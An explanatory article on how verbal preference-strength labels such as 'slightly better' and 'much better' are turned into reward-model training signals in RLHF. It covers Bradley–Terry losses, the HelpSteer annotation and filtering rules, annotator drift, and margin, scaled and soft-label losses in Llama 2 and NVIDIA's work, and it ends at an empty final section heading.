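# How verbal labels for graded preferences distort the strength of feedback signals

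## How a graded preference becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers start with a model that can follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

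Many developers ask raters which answer they prefer and how much better they find it, which is called *preference strength*. Developers use *verbal labels*, words that stand for a degree of quality or preference, to capture this strength. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's raters for the Llama 3 models chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better".

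Feedback is more useful when it records how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. To choose, the system needs to know how much people prefer the good result to the mediocre one, not just that they prefer it. Strength also helps with comparisons nobody made. If people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, they should prefer B to C. In simulations that used response time as a proxy for strength, since people tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference, a reward model with this extra signal needed only 61 to 83 percent as much data to match a standard one.

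### From a feeling to a score

Suppose a rater named Mira reads two answers to a question about fixing a leaking tap. Answer A tells the reader to shut off the water first, and answer B leaves that out. Mira prefers A by a fair amount, so she clicks "better". The software stores "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, so it adds a 2 to a file with thousands of other judgments.

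To train a reward model on that file, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It starts from the *reward gap*, the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, and turns it into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.30), or about 0.77, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

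Training then lowers a loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0 and 0.26 when the gap is 1.2 in favour of the chosen answer, so lowering the loss widens the gap. The push from each comparison equals one minus the probability given to the rater's choice, so it is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.23 at a gap of 1.2. This calculation doesn't use Mira's 2, so the push would have been the same if she had clicked "slightly better" or "much better".

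Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded judgments to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, even when raters have also recorded how strong their preference is. Some early RLHF work collected ratings on an eight-point scale and still reduced them to a binary signal. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues write, Meta treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded comparisons with the two weaker labels. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that these methods typically multiply the reward gap by one fixed sensitivity for the whole dataset, which in effect treats every choice as equally decisive. Some developers do use the strength ratings, by subtracting a margin from the gap or by multiplying the loss, so that a stronger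 label counts for more.

Binary data contains some information about preference strength. If 77 of a hundred raters choose answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of about 1.2 without any strength labels. With only one or two judgments per pair, a reward model has to learn strength by generalising across comparisons, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

The gap reflects how many people would agree, which is not obviously the same as how strongly any of them feels. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a typo. Ninety-nine people in a hundred might prefer the clean one, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6, even though hardly any of them would care much. Liu and colleagues would remove the ambiguity by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. That gives the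 phrase a number that fits the formula, but it also requires raters to predict what other people would prefer instead of reporting their own feeling. The experiments varied the number of levels and the share of ties, so they don't show how well human raters would make these predictions.

### Order without distance

When "better" is stored as 2, what the 2 means depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) drew the distinction between ordinal and interval scales that researchers still use. On an *ordinal scale*, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, the numbers give only an order, so any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. On an *interval scale*, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in what is measured. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size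 as the step from 20 to 30.

Verbal labels only put preferences in order of strength, so numbering them 1, 2 and 3 is no more correct than numbering them 1, 5 and 6. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, each extra unit of reward gap multiplies the odds that the higher-reward response is preferred by the same factor, about 2.7, wherever on the scale it falls. A developer who trains a reward model on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore assumes, without the raters having said so, that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better".

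Labels alone may not show which of two chatbots raters prefer more strongly. Suppose that, against the same rival, chatbot X earns one "slightly better" and one "much better", while chatbot Y earns "better" twice. If the three labels are scored 1, 2 and 3, both chatbots average 2. But if the actual strengths of preference behind the labels are 0.5, 1.2 and 3, X is ahead, 1.75 to 1.2. If they are 0.5, 2 and 2.5, Y is ahead, 2 to 1.5.

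Stevens wrote that averages of ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but that researchers often get useful results from them anyway, and he saw little point in a ban. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) are much more critical in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert" (a Likert scale is a set of ordered response categories) and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated the steps as equal. They showed that this can create differences where none exist, hide real ones, and reverse which of two groups has the higher mean, and that averaging over several questions doesn't fix the problem. They studied statistical analysis in psychology, so applying their warning to reward models is an inference, though the step of assigning numbers to ordered categories is the same.

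### A label as a band between thresholds

Statistics offers a better picture of what a rater does. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, use the example of a survey question about whether the government should fund stem-cell research, with the replies "definitely not fund", "probably not fund", "probably fund" and "definitely fund". They assume that each reply reflects an opinion that varies continuously and can't be observed directly. Three *thresholds* divide this hidden scale into four bands, one for each reply. If opinions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the band for "probably not fund" runs from −1 to 1, then 68 percent of people will give that reply. The bands can differ in width, and Bürkner and Vuorre caution that nobody knows in advance whether the distances between labels are the same for different people.

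In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to reward modelling. The reward gap serves as the hidden scale, and training estimates the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to choose a number for "better" by hand. They tested this on HelpSteer2, a public set of human comparisons with seven levels of preference. On 448 comparisons that the model had not seen, it predicted the rater's exact level 30 percent of the time and came within one level 73 percent of the time. Reward models trained with hand-picked numbers, with thresholds fitted to their scores afterwards, reached at best 16 and 49 percent. The labels evidently contain information about strength, and a model can learn a good part of it. Some of the remaining misses may occur because raters draw the lines between levels in different places.

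Mira and her colleague Tom read the same two answers about the leaking tap, and both prefer A by exactly 1.2 on the hidden scale. Mira starts saying "better" at 1.0, so she clicks "better" and the file records a 2. Tom starts saying "better" at 1.5, so he clicks "slightly better" and the file records a 1. Neither has made a mistake. Their records differ only because they use the word "better" differently.

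Real raters are less consistent than this, and the model used by Afsharrad and colleagues allows for some randomness. At a gap of 1.2, Mira would choose "better" or something stronger with probability σ(1.2 − 1.0), about 0.55, and Tom with probability σ(1.2 − 1.5), about 0.43. They may well choose the same label on any one comparison, but over a thousand similar comparisons, Mira would choose "better" or something stronger roughly 120 more times than Tom.

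How much this matters depends on what the developer does next. If the developer keeps only the direction, both records become "A over B", and the disagreement disappears along with all other information about strength. If the developer multiplies the loss by the stored number, Mira's judgment counts twice as much as Tom's. Meta's rule for Llama 3 keeps comparisons marked "better" and discards those marked "slightly better", so it would keep Mira's judgment for training and discard Tom's. A rater's private threshold can therefore influence a reward model even when the training loss uses no measure of strength.

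### Compression, shift and spread

*Compression* is distortion that gives different preference strengths the same label or number. If Mira says "better" for any gap from 1.0 to 2.5, then gaps of 1.1 and 2.4 both become a 2, although their Bradley–Terry probabilities are 0.75 and 0.92. The strongest label compresses more because its band has no upper limit. Discarding strength altogether is the most extreme form of compression.

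*Shift* is distortion in which a label stands for a systematically different strength in another group, language or setting. Suppose everyone in Mira's country starts saying "better" at a strength of 1.0 and everyone in Tom's at 1.5. "Better" then signals a stronger preference in Tom's country, and a developer who pools the two sets of labels will underrate the preferences of people there. Estimating thresholds for each group can in principle correct shift. Afsharrad and colleagues tested something close to it by moving labels one level in 25 to 100 percent of their training data. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ranged from 0.81 to 0.85, against 0.84 with the original labels. The researchers credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the change. But RewardBench only checks whether the better answer gets the higher score, so a reward model could do well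 on it and still have the strengths wrong.

*Spread* is distortion in which readers within one group give the same label different strengths. If Mira and Tom work in the same office, share a native language and follow the same written instructions, their different thresholds are a case of spread. Spread is harder to correct than shift because no single set of thresholds fits them both, and a developer may have too few judgments from each to estimate two sets. The developer can work around this by comparing each reader's judgments only with that reader's other judgments. Kaufmann and colleagues do this with response times, because a slow reader's quick answer may take longer than a fast reader's hesitant one. The same method should work for labels, since a "better" from someone who rarely uses the word probably indicates a stronger preference than one from someone who uses it often.

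### Giving the model the words

Developers can also skip the conversion to a number and give the phrase itself to the language model as text. In *feedback-conditioned training*, the model learns to produce an answer given a description of that answer's quality, and developers later ask it for an answer that fits the best description. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the original language they keep, from those that keep whole written critiques to those that reduce a comparison to a single number, as the reward model does with Mira's click.

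On this route, nobody has to assign "better" a value such as 2. How far "better" lies from "much better" depends instead on what the language model learned from its training text. If the model responds to both phrases in the same way, this is also compression, but it happens when the model reads the labels.

Grading also relies on words when there is no human rater. A *judge model* is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers in place of a person. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, or of descriptions of each score, that a person or judge model uses to grade an answer.

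Words can add information as well as lose it, as rubrics show. In a sample five-point scale from Lambert, a 5 is "excellent: correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 2 is "poor: partially correct but confusing or incomplete". From the number 2 alone, a rater would learn only that the answer belongs near the bottom. From the description, the rater also learns that a partly correct answer can still earn a 2 if it is confusing. This extra content can help or harm a language model that trains on the text, depending on whether it is right. Tayal and colleagues warn that models which learn from full critiques may come to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

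## How HelpSteer annotators use "slightly better", "better" and "much better"

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published collections totalling tens of thousands of comparisons, along with the instructions the annotators followed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of these collections, which Afsharrad and colleagues later used to test their learned thresholds.

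Annotators working for the data company Scale AI read a prompt and two answers. They first scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose one of seven options and wrote a justification. Six options compare the answers, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" (stored as −3) to "Response 2 is much better than Response 1" (stored as 3). The seventh, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs in which both answers are too bad to be worth comparing. Three to five people labelled most pairs independently.

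Annotators could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to commit to a choice and look more closely at small differences. An annotator who found two answers equally good had to pick the shorter one and call it "slightly better". That label can therefore mean either a small preference or none, and a reward model trained on such pairs may learn to favour shorter answers from annotators who had no preference. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the answers were equal.

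Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6 percent of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5 percent. Most of that difference comes from "slightly better", which they chose for Response 2 in 18.5 percent of pairs and for Response 1 in 14.8 percent. People with no real preference may sometimes pick the answer they read last, and that effect should be largest at the weakest label. But helpfulness scores also tend to be higher for Response 2, so stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

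### What the instructions allow

| Label | Stored as | When an annotator should choose it |
|---|---|---|
| slightly better | −1 or 1 | The difference is minor or a matter of taste, and the answers are equal in correctness and in following instructions |
| better | −2 or 2 | One answer is clearly better but the other is still appropriate; or the better one misses some instructions while the other misses all of them or is wrong; or both are correct and one is clearer or better formatted |
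| much better | −3 or 3 | One answer is correct and the other isn't; or one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't; or they differ greatly in readability and formatting |

These definitions narrow the choice of label. In the leaking-tap example, answer B doesn't mention shutting off the water. An incomplete answer is less correct under the guidelines, so neither Mira nor Tom could call A "slightly better". They would still have to decide whether B is acceptable but incomplete, which makes A "better", or incorrect, which makes A "much better".

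Under the definitions, annotators also judge what kind of mistake the worse answer contains rather than how much better the other one is. Suppose two excellent biographies of Marie Curie differ only in that one misdates a lecture. An annotator who follows the rule to the letter must choose "much better" because only one answer is correct, even though few readers would care about the error. For formatting and readability, annotators have only "minor" and "major" to go by, which are also vague.

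The worked examples don't do much to clarify the labels either. In the example for "slightly better", both answers explain photosynthesis correctly, but one has nicer formatting and more facts. The example for "better" compares two short paragraphs on renewable energy, and its only justification is that one "could consider" the first better because of its additional information. An annotator could reasonably swap those two labels. The example for "much better" is easier to label, because the prompt asks for a list with lower-case markers and the worse answer uses capitals and also gets facts about respiration wrong.

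### From several labels to one

To give each pair a single label, Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded to the nearest whole number. They dropped pairs where those three labels spanned more than two points, which removed 10 percent of pairs. Their example is a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they dropped the pair. If they had kept it, the average of 1.33 would have been rounded to 1, and the dataset would have recorded Response 2 as "slightly better", a label none of the four annotators had chosen.

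For another 22 percent of pairs, the average label rounded to 0, as it does for the labels −1, −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues took a near-zero average as a sign of low confidence and excluded these pairs from training, which left 7,118 comparisons. The seven levels that Afsharrad and colleagues tried to predict include this 0, which comes only from averaging because annotators could not select it.

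The filtering raised agreement sharply. Weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The version that Wang and colleagues used squares the distance between labels:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between raters) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

Kappa weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the two labels, so −3 versus 3 counts as 36, −1 versus 1 as 4, and "slightly better" versus "better" for the same answer as 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, so the squared disagreement was about half of what chance would produce. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the first two filters and to 0.878 after the zeros were also removed.

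Much of that rise results from the rules. The labels −1 and 1 are two points apart, and any other two labels on opposite sides of zero are further apart. Three labels that pass the spread rule can therefore favor different answers only if they are all −1s and 1s, and the average of any such mixture rounds to 0. Once the zeros are removed, the labels that remain for each pair must all favor the same answer, though they can still differ in strength by up to two steps.

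A pair can stay in the dataset even when the disagreement about it is dropped. Suppose five annotators choose 3, 3, 2, −1 and −3. The closest three scores are 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.67, so the pair enters the dataset as "much better". Yet two of the five annotators preferred the other answer, and a 60 percent majority corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.4 in the Bradley–Terry model. The pair gets the same final label as one on which all five chose "much better".

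Averaging the labels, which happens before any reward model is trained, also assumes that the steps between them are equal. A pair labelled 1, 3 and 3 has an average of 2.33, which rounds to 2, or "better". But if "slightly better", "better" and "much better" stand for strengths of 0.5, 1.2 and 3, the average strength is 2.17, which is closer to "much better". The median label would also be "much better", and using it requires only that the labels be in the right order. The spread rule and weighted kappa depend on the same numbering as the average. They count the change from "Response 1 is slightly better" to "Response 2 is slightly better" as two steps, although it may be the smallest change on the scale for an annotator who sees almost no difference.

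### Labels and helpfulness scores

Wang and colleagues subtracted one answer's helpfulness score, on a five-point scale, from the other's and found a correlation of 0.90 between this difference and the preference label. The difference was one point for 58.0 percent of slight preferences and three or four points for 93.4 percent of strong preferences. Stronger labels therefore generally go with bigger differences in score.

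The check is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the same people scored the answers and then chose the labels. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 1 is unlikely to call the first "slightly better", even if they might have done so without scoring them first. The correlation may partly reflect people's wish to be consistent. An independent check would need one group to give the scores and another to choose the labels.

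The preference labels record some differences that the scores don't. Among pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score, 45.5 percent still showed a preference after the annotators' labels were averaged. A direct comparison can recover some of the distinctions lost in a five-point scale. Annotators had no tie option, so some of these preferences may come from the rule about choosing the shorter answer, but their labels didn't cancel out in these pairs.

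### The same words in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger NVIDIA collection, with 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It covers general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The six comparative labels and nearly all the filtering stayed the same, but the definitions changed. Annotators now had to base preference strength mainly on the difference between the two helpfulness scores: 0 to 1 points for "slightly better", 1 to 2 for "better" and 2 or more for "much better".

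The bands overlap. A one-point difference fits both "slightly better" and "better", and a two-point difference fits both "better" and "much better". Mira and Tom could agree on every score, follow the guidelines faithfully and still choose different labels. The bands are also uneven, since "much better" runs from two points to the maximum of four. Their midpoints are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, so the step from "better" to "much better" is half as large again as the one before it, while the stored numbers 1, 2 and 3 make the steps equal. (The midpoints are only a rough guide, because differences of four points may be rare.)

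The rewriting also changed what some labels mean. HelpSteer2 annotators were supposed to choose "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other wasn't, while HelpSteer3 annotators were supposed to choose it only when one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, the Curie biography with the wrong lecture date might score 4 and the other biography 5, which makes the other "slightly better" or "better". The same pair could therefore receive a 3 in HelpSteer2 and a 1 in HelpSteer3 even if the annotators' opinion of it was the same. A developer who pools the two datasets treats their scores as if they were on the same scale.

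The distribution of labels also differed between groups of annotators. The standard deviations in this table measure how far the averaged labels spread around their mean. ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Where labels peak | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 | 1.72 |
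| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 | 1.70 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, while the annotators at Translated hedged more. If so, "slightly better" means a stronger preference from a multilingual annotator than from an English-language one, which would be a case of shift. But Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, where the labels peak near 0. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from the older ShareGPT collection, so the answers differed less in quality. But the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels look like those for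 general questions. Neither explanation alone fits all five rows. Giving the same pairs to both companies would show how much of the difference comes from the annotators.

### Predicting another annotator's choice

If "much better" expresses a stronger preference than "slightly better", other people should be more likely to agree with it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair, they set aside one annotator's label. If the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer, the researchers averaged the strength of those labels and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that answer too.

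When the average strength was between 1 and 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed in 96.35 percent of 3,236 cases. Agreement was 100 percent both in the 1,864 cases above 1.5 but below 2.5 and in the 2,065 cases at 2.5 or higher. A larger sample of 57,566 held-out labels gave a similar difference of about 4 points between the strongest and weakest groups. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, but warn that the result doesn't show that the labels are equally spaced or work as estimates of confidence. It also can't show whether a strong label reflects a bigger difference between the answers or a prompt on which people waver less.

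A further problem is that NVIDIA's filtering guarantees the two perfect scores. According to NVIDIA, the release contains individual preferences from up to three annotators per pair, already filtered so that they span no more than two points. If two annotators choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 2, a third label on the other side of zero would break this rule and exclude the pair from the dataset. A held-out annotator can disagree with the other two about which response is better only when the labels are 1, 1 and −1, or the reverse, which always puts the case in the weakest group.

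The counts fit this explanation exactly. The test used 2,467 pairs, which at three labels per pair would give 7,401 held-out labels, but the actual total was 7,165, or 236 fewer. A pair that splits two to one loses two of its three labels, because setting aside either member of the majority leaves two people who disagree. So 118 split pairs would account for the gap, and 118 is also 3.65 percent of the 3,236 cases in the weakest group. The test therefore shows little about how strength labels relate to agreement among annotators in general. It would be more informative on the labels from before filtering.

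The evidence for strength labels is weaker in another dataset, MultiPref. Its 227 crowdworkers compared answers and marked each preference as slight or clear, with four judgments per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with each annotator's comparisons ranked by these labels. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test rose by 0.6 percentage points over a standard Bradley–Terry model, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

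Agreement was the more useful signal in that experiment. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that people report their own strength of preference noisily, and they note that the method can learn only from comparisons with different labels, which limited how much data it could use. Annotators also can't express much with only two labels. The result gives reason to doubt that strength labels alone help training much, but it doesn't show that HelpSteer's finer labels would do equally badly.

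### When the bar moves

Mira's threshold might also change between January and December. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for such a change on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". They kept only the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

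For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes on a small set of models, so the ranking was steady only from late 2023 on.

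Chen and colleagues describe voters as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold of acceptable quality. More rejections could mean that this threshold has risen, that voters notice more flaws, or that the prompts have become harder for the models. The trend hardly changed, at 1.57 points a month, after adjusting for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers were harsher the later they arrived. A change in the voters is therefore the most likely explanation, though the records contain no prompt text and identify voters only by network address. The data can't show whether the threshold rose or voters noticed more flaws.

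The nearest HelpSteer equivalent to "both are bad" is "Neither response is valid". For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any annotator chose it, so stricter annotators would remove more pairs and change which comparisons reach training. It is unknown whether "better" and "much better" drift in the same way, because Arena voters don't say how much better the winner is. HelpSteer3 links these labels to score differences, which might limit such drift. If an annotator becomes stricter and lowers scores of 5 and 3 to 4 and 2, the difference is still two points. But scores of 3 and 1 would become 2 and 1, because 1 is the lowest score, and the pair would get a weaker label.

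Developers could correct for drift by regularly giving annotators some unchanged comparisons. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this on the Arena data. For each of eighteen fixed models, they estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting that change cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### Changing only the words

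The cleanest test would give two groups of annotators the same pairs and instructions but different strength labels. No such experiment seems to have been published on preference collection for AI training. The closest experiments change the wording of the question instead of the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw one of three wordings of the question about which behaviour they preferred. Two were meant to nudge them towards a particular theory of how people form preferences, and the third was neutral. The wording moved their choices towards the intended theory, but the effect was fairly small.

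*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also includes a survey on wording, with questions such as how much people "like" an answer and how much they "prefer" it. The survey had only 15 participants, who answered on a scale from 1 to 100, so it can't show what would happen if a developer replaced "slightly better" with "a bit better" or "better" with "clearly better". The move from HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3 can't show this either, because the labels stayed the same while the definitions, prompts, models and annotators all changed.

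## Fixed numbers for comparative labels in Llama 2

A developer who wants to use strength labels in training has to decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". For its Llama 2 models, Meta chose the numbers by hand. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, picked one and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". In one version of the training, Meta gave these labels the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 and subtracted the value from the reward gap:

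loss = −log σ(reward gap − m)

The number m is the *margin*. Suppose a reward model scores the better answer about the leaking tap 1 point higher than the other. Under the ordinary loss, the push to widen that gap is 0.27. If the label is "significantly better", the formula replaces the gap of 1 with 1 − 3 = −2, as if the model had preferred the worse answer, and the push rises to 0.88. For "slightly better" the push is 0.50, and for "negligibly better" it stays at 0.27. Meta also tried smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which reduce the push for "significantly better" to 0.50.

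When training uses a margin, reward gaps no longer match the probabilities that raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose 77 of a hundred raters choose answer A, 23 choose B, and all hundred call their choice "significantly better". Training without a margin produces a reward gap of 1.2, which corresponds to 77 percent in the Bradley–Terry formula. A margin of 3 raises the gap to about 3.9, which corresponds to 98 percent. The raters' choices are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the margin the developer picked.

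### Small gains and more extreme scores

Meta tested the schedules on held-out comparisons. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the annotator's preferred answer higher.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
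| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Either schedule added about half a point of accuracy overall, with the largest gain on the most clearly different pairs. Tripling the margins added only another 0.3 points on those pairs and lowered accuracy on the most similar ones by 0.7. Meta gives no error bars, and differences this small could partly be due to chance. Meta could accept the loss on similar pairs because it thought accuracy on clearly different answers mattered most for improving the chat model.

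The model trained without margins agreed with annotators on 79.1 percent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.5 percent of the "negligibly better" ones, even though its training did not use the strength labels. This difference is better evidence that strength labels carry information than the perfect scores in the previous section's HelpSteer3 test, which filtering guaranteed.

The same accuracies also offer a rough check on the equal steps between the margins 3, 2, 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the accuracies into gaps of 1.33, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.18. The step from "better" to "significantly better" is about twice as large as the step below it and nearly three times as large as the lowest one. Only the relative sizes mean much, because a more accurate reward model would increase all of them. Still, these results don't suggest that the steps are equal.

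Margins also made the scores more extreme. Scores on Meta's test set split into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split sharper. The likely reason is that, with a margin, training keeps separating answers that the model already ranks correctly. Under the formula, the push to widen a gap of 4 is 0.02 without a margin and 0.27 with a margin of 3. *Llama 2* warns that PPO, the algorithm that then trains the language model on these scores, can be sensitive to such changes, and suggests more work on calibration. Meta's final reward models did give higher average scores to answers that people rated higher on a seven-point scale.

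From batch to batch, "negligibly better/unsure" became much more common and "significantly better" became rarer. Meta attributes this to its improving models, since annotators find it hard to choose between two good answers. Because each label kept the same number, the average margin must have fallen during the project, although nobody had decided that strength should count for less.

### Multiplying the loss or softening the label

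NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

loss = −m · log σ(reward gap)

They liken this *scaled loss* to sampling the strongly labelled pairs more often. A "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs, the same ratio as in the Arena-Hard benchmark, which counts a strong verdict as three wins. Unlike the margin loss, the scaled loss doesn't assume that the gap should be at least m.

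Another method turns each label into a probability p, called a *soft label*:

loss = −p · log σ(reward gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−reward gap)

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this method to Apple's 2024 report on its language models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of p for four labels. The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals p, so each label has a target reward gap. The next table compares the three methods at a reward gap of 1.

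| Label | Value of m | Push with margin | Push with scaling | Soft label | Target gap | Push with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.22 |
| Better | 2 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 | −0.08 |

With scaling, a pair labeled 3 always gets three times the push of a pair labeled 1, whatever the gap. With margins, the ratio depends on how the model already scores the two answers. If it scores the wrong answer 2 points higher, the pushes are 0.99 for label 3 and 0.95 for label 1, so the label makes almost no difference. If it scores the right answer 4 points higher, they are 0.27 and 0.05. The strength label therefore matters mostly on pairs the model already gets right when margins are used, whereas with scaling it matters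 just as much on the model's mistakes.

The two methods also treat a strongly opposed minority differently. Suppose 77 raters find answer A "slightly better" and 23 find answer B "much better". Under scaling, the weighted vote is 77 to 69, and the gap settles at 0.1, almost a tie. Under the margin loss, it settles at about 1.9, whether the 23 say "much better" or only "slightly better". This is because the push from a single comparison can't exceed 1, and the push from each minority comparison is already close to that limit with the weaker label.

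Of these methods, only soft labels can narrow a gap. At a gap of 1, a "negligibly better" label gives a push of −0.08, because the model already assigns the preferred response a probability above 65 percent. This should prevent the runaway scores that Meta saw. The label probabilities fall in equal steps of 0.10, but the target gaps fall by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5. That spacing happens to resemble the one implied by Meta's accuracies, although it also comes from numbers that somebody chose.

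### Three losses on the same comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with each of three losses on the same 6,766 HelpSteer2 comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, where "Chat-Hard" requires a choice between a good answer and a great one. For the last column, they started instead from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

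| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, from helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

The margin model ties with the regular one overall only because a 4.1-point gain on safety offsets losses on reasoning and Chat-Hard. The loss on Chat-Hard is consistent with Meta's finding that large margins hurt when answers are similar. Scaling added 1.2 points to the regular score, but starting from the helpfulness model added just as much without using the strength labels.

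Results from smaller models are more mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. Scaling did better than margins in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and test, and worse in five. In the combination closest to NVIDIA's, Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, margins scored 80.2 and scaling 75.7. Running only one of these experiments could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which loss is better.

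### Why Llama 3 has no margin

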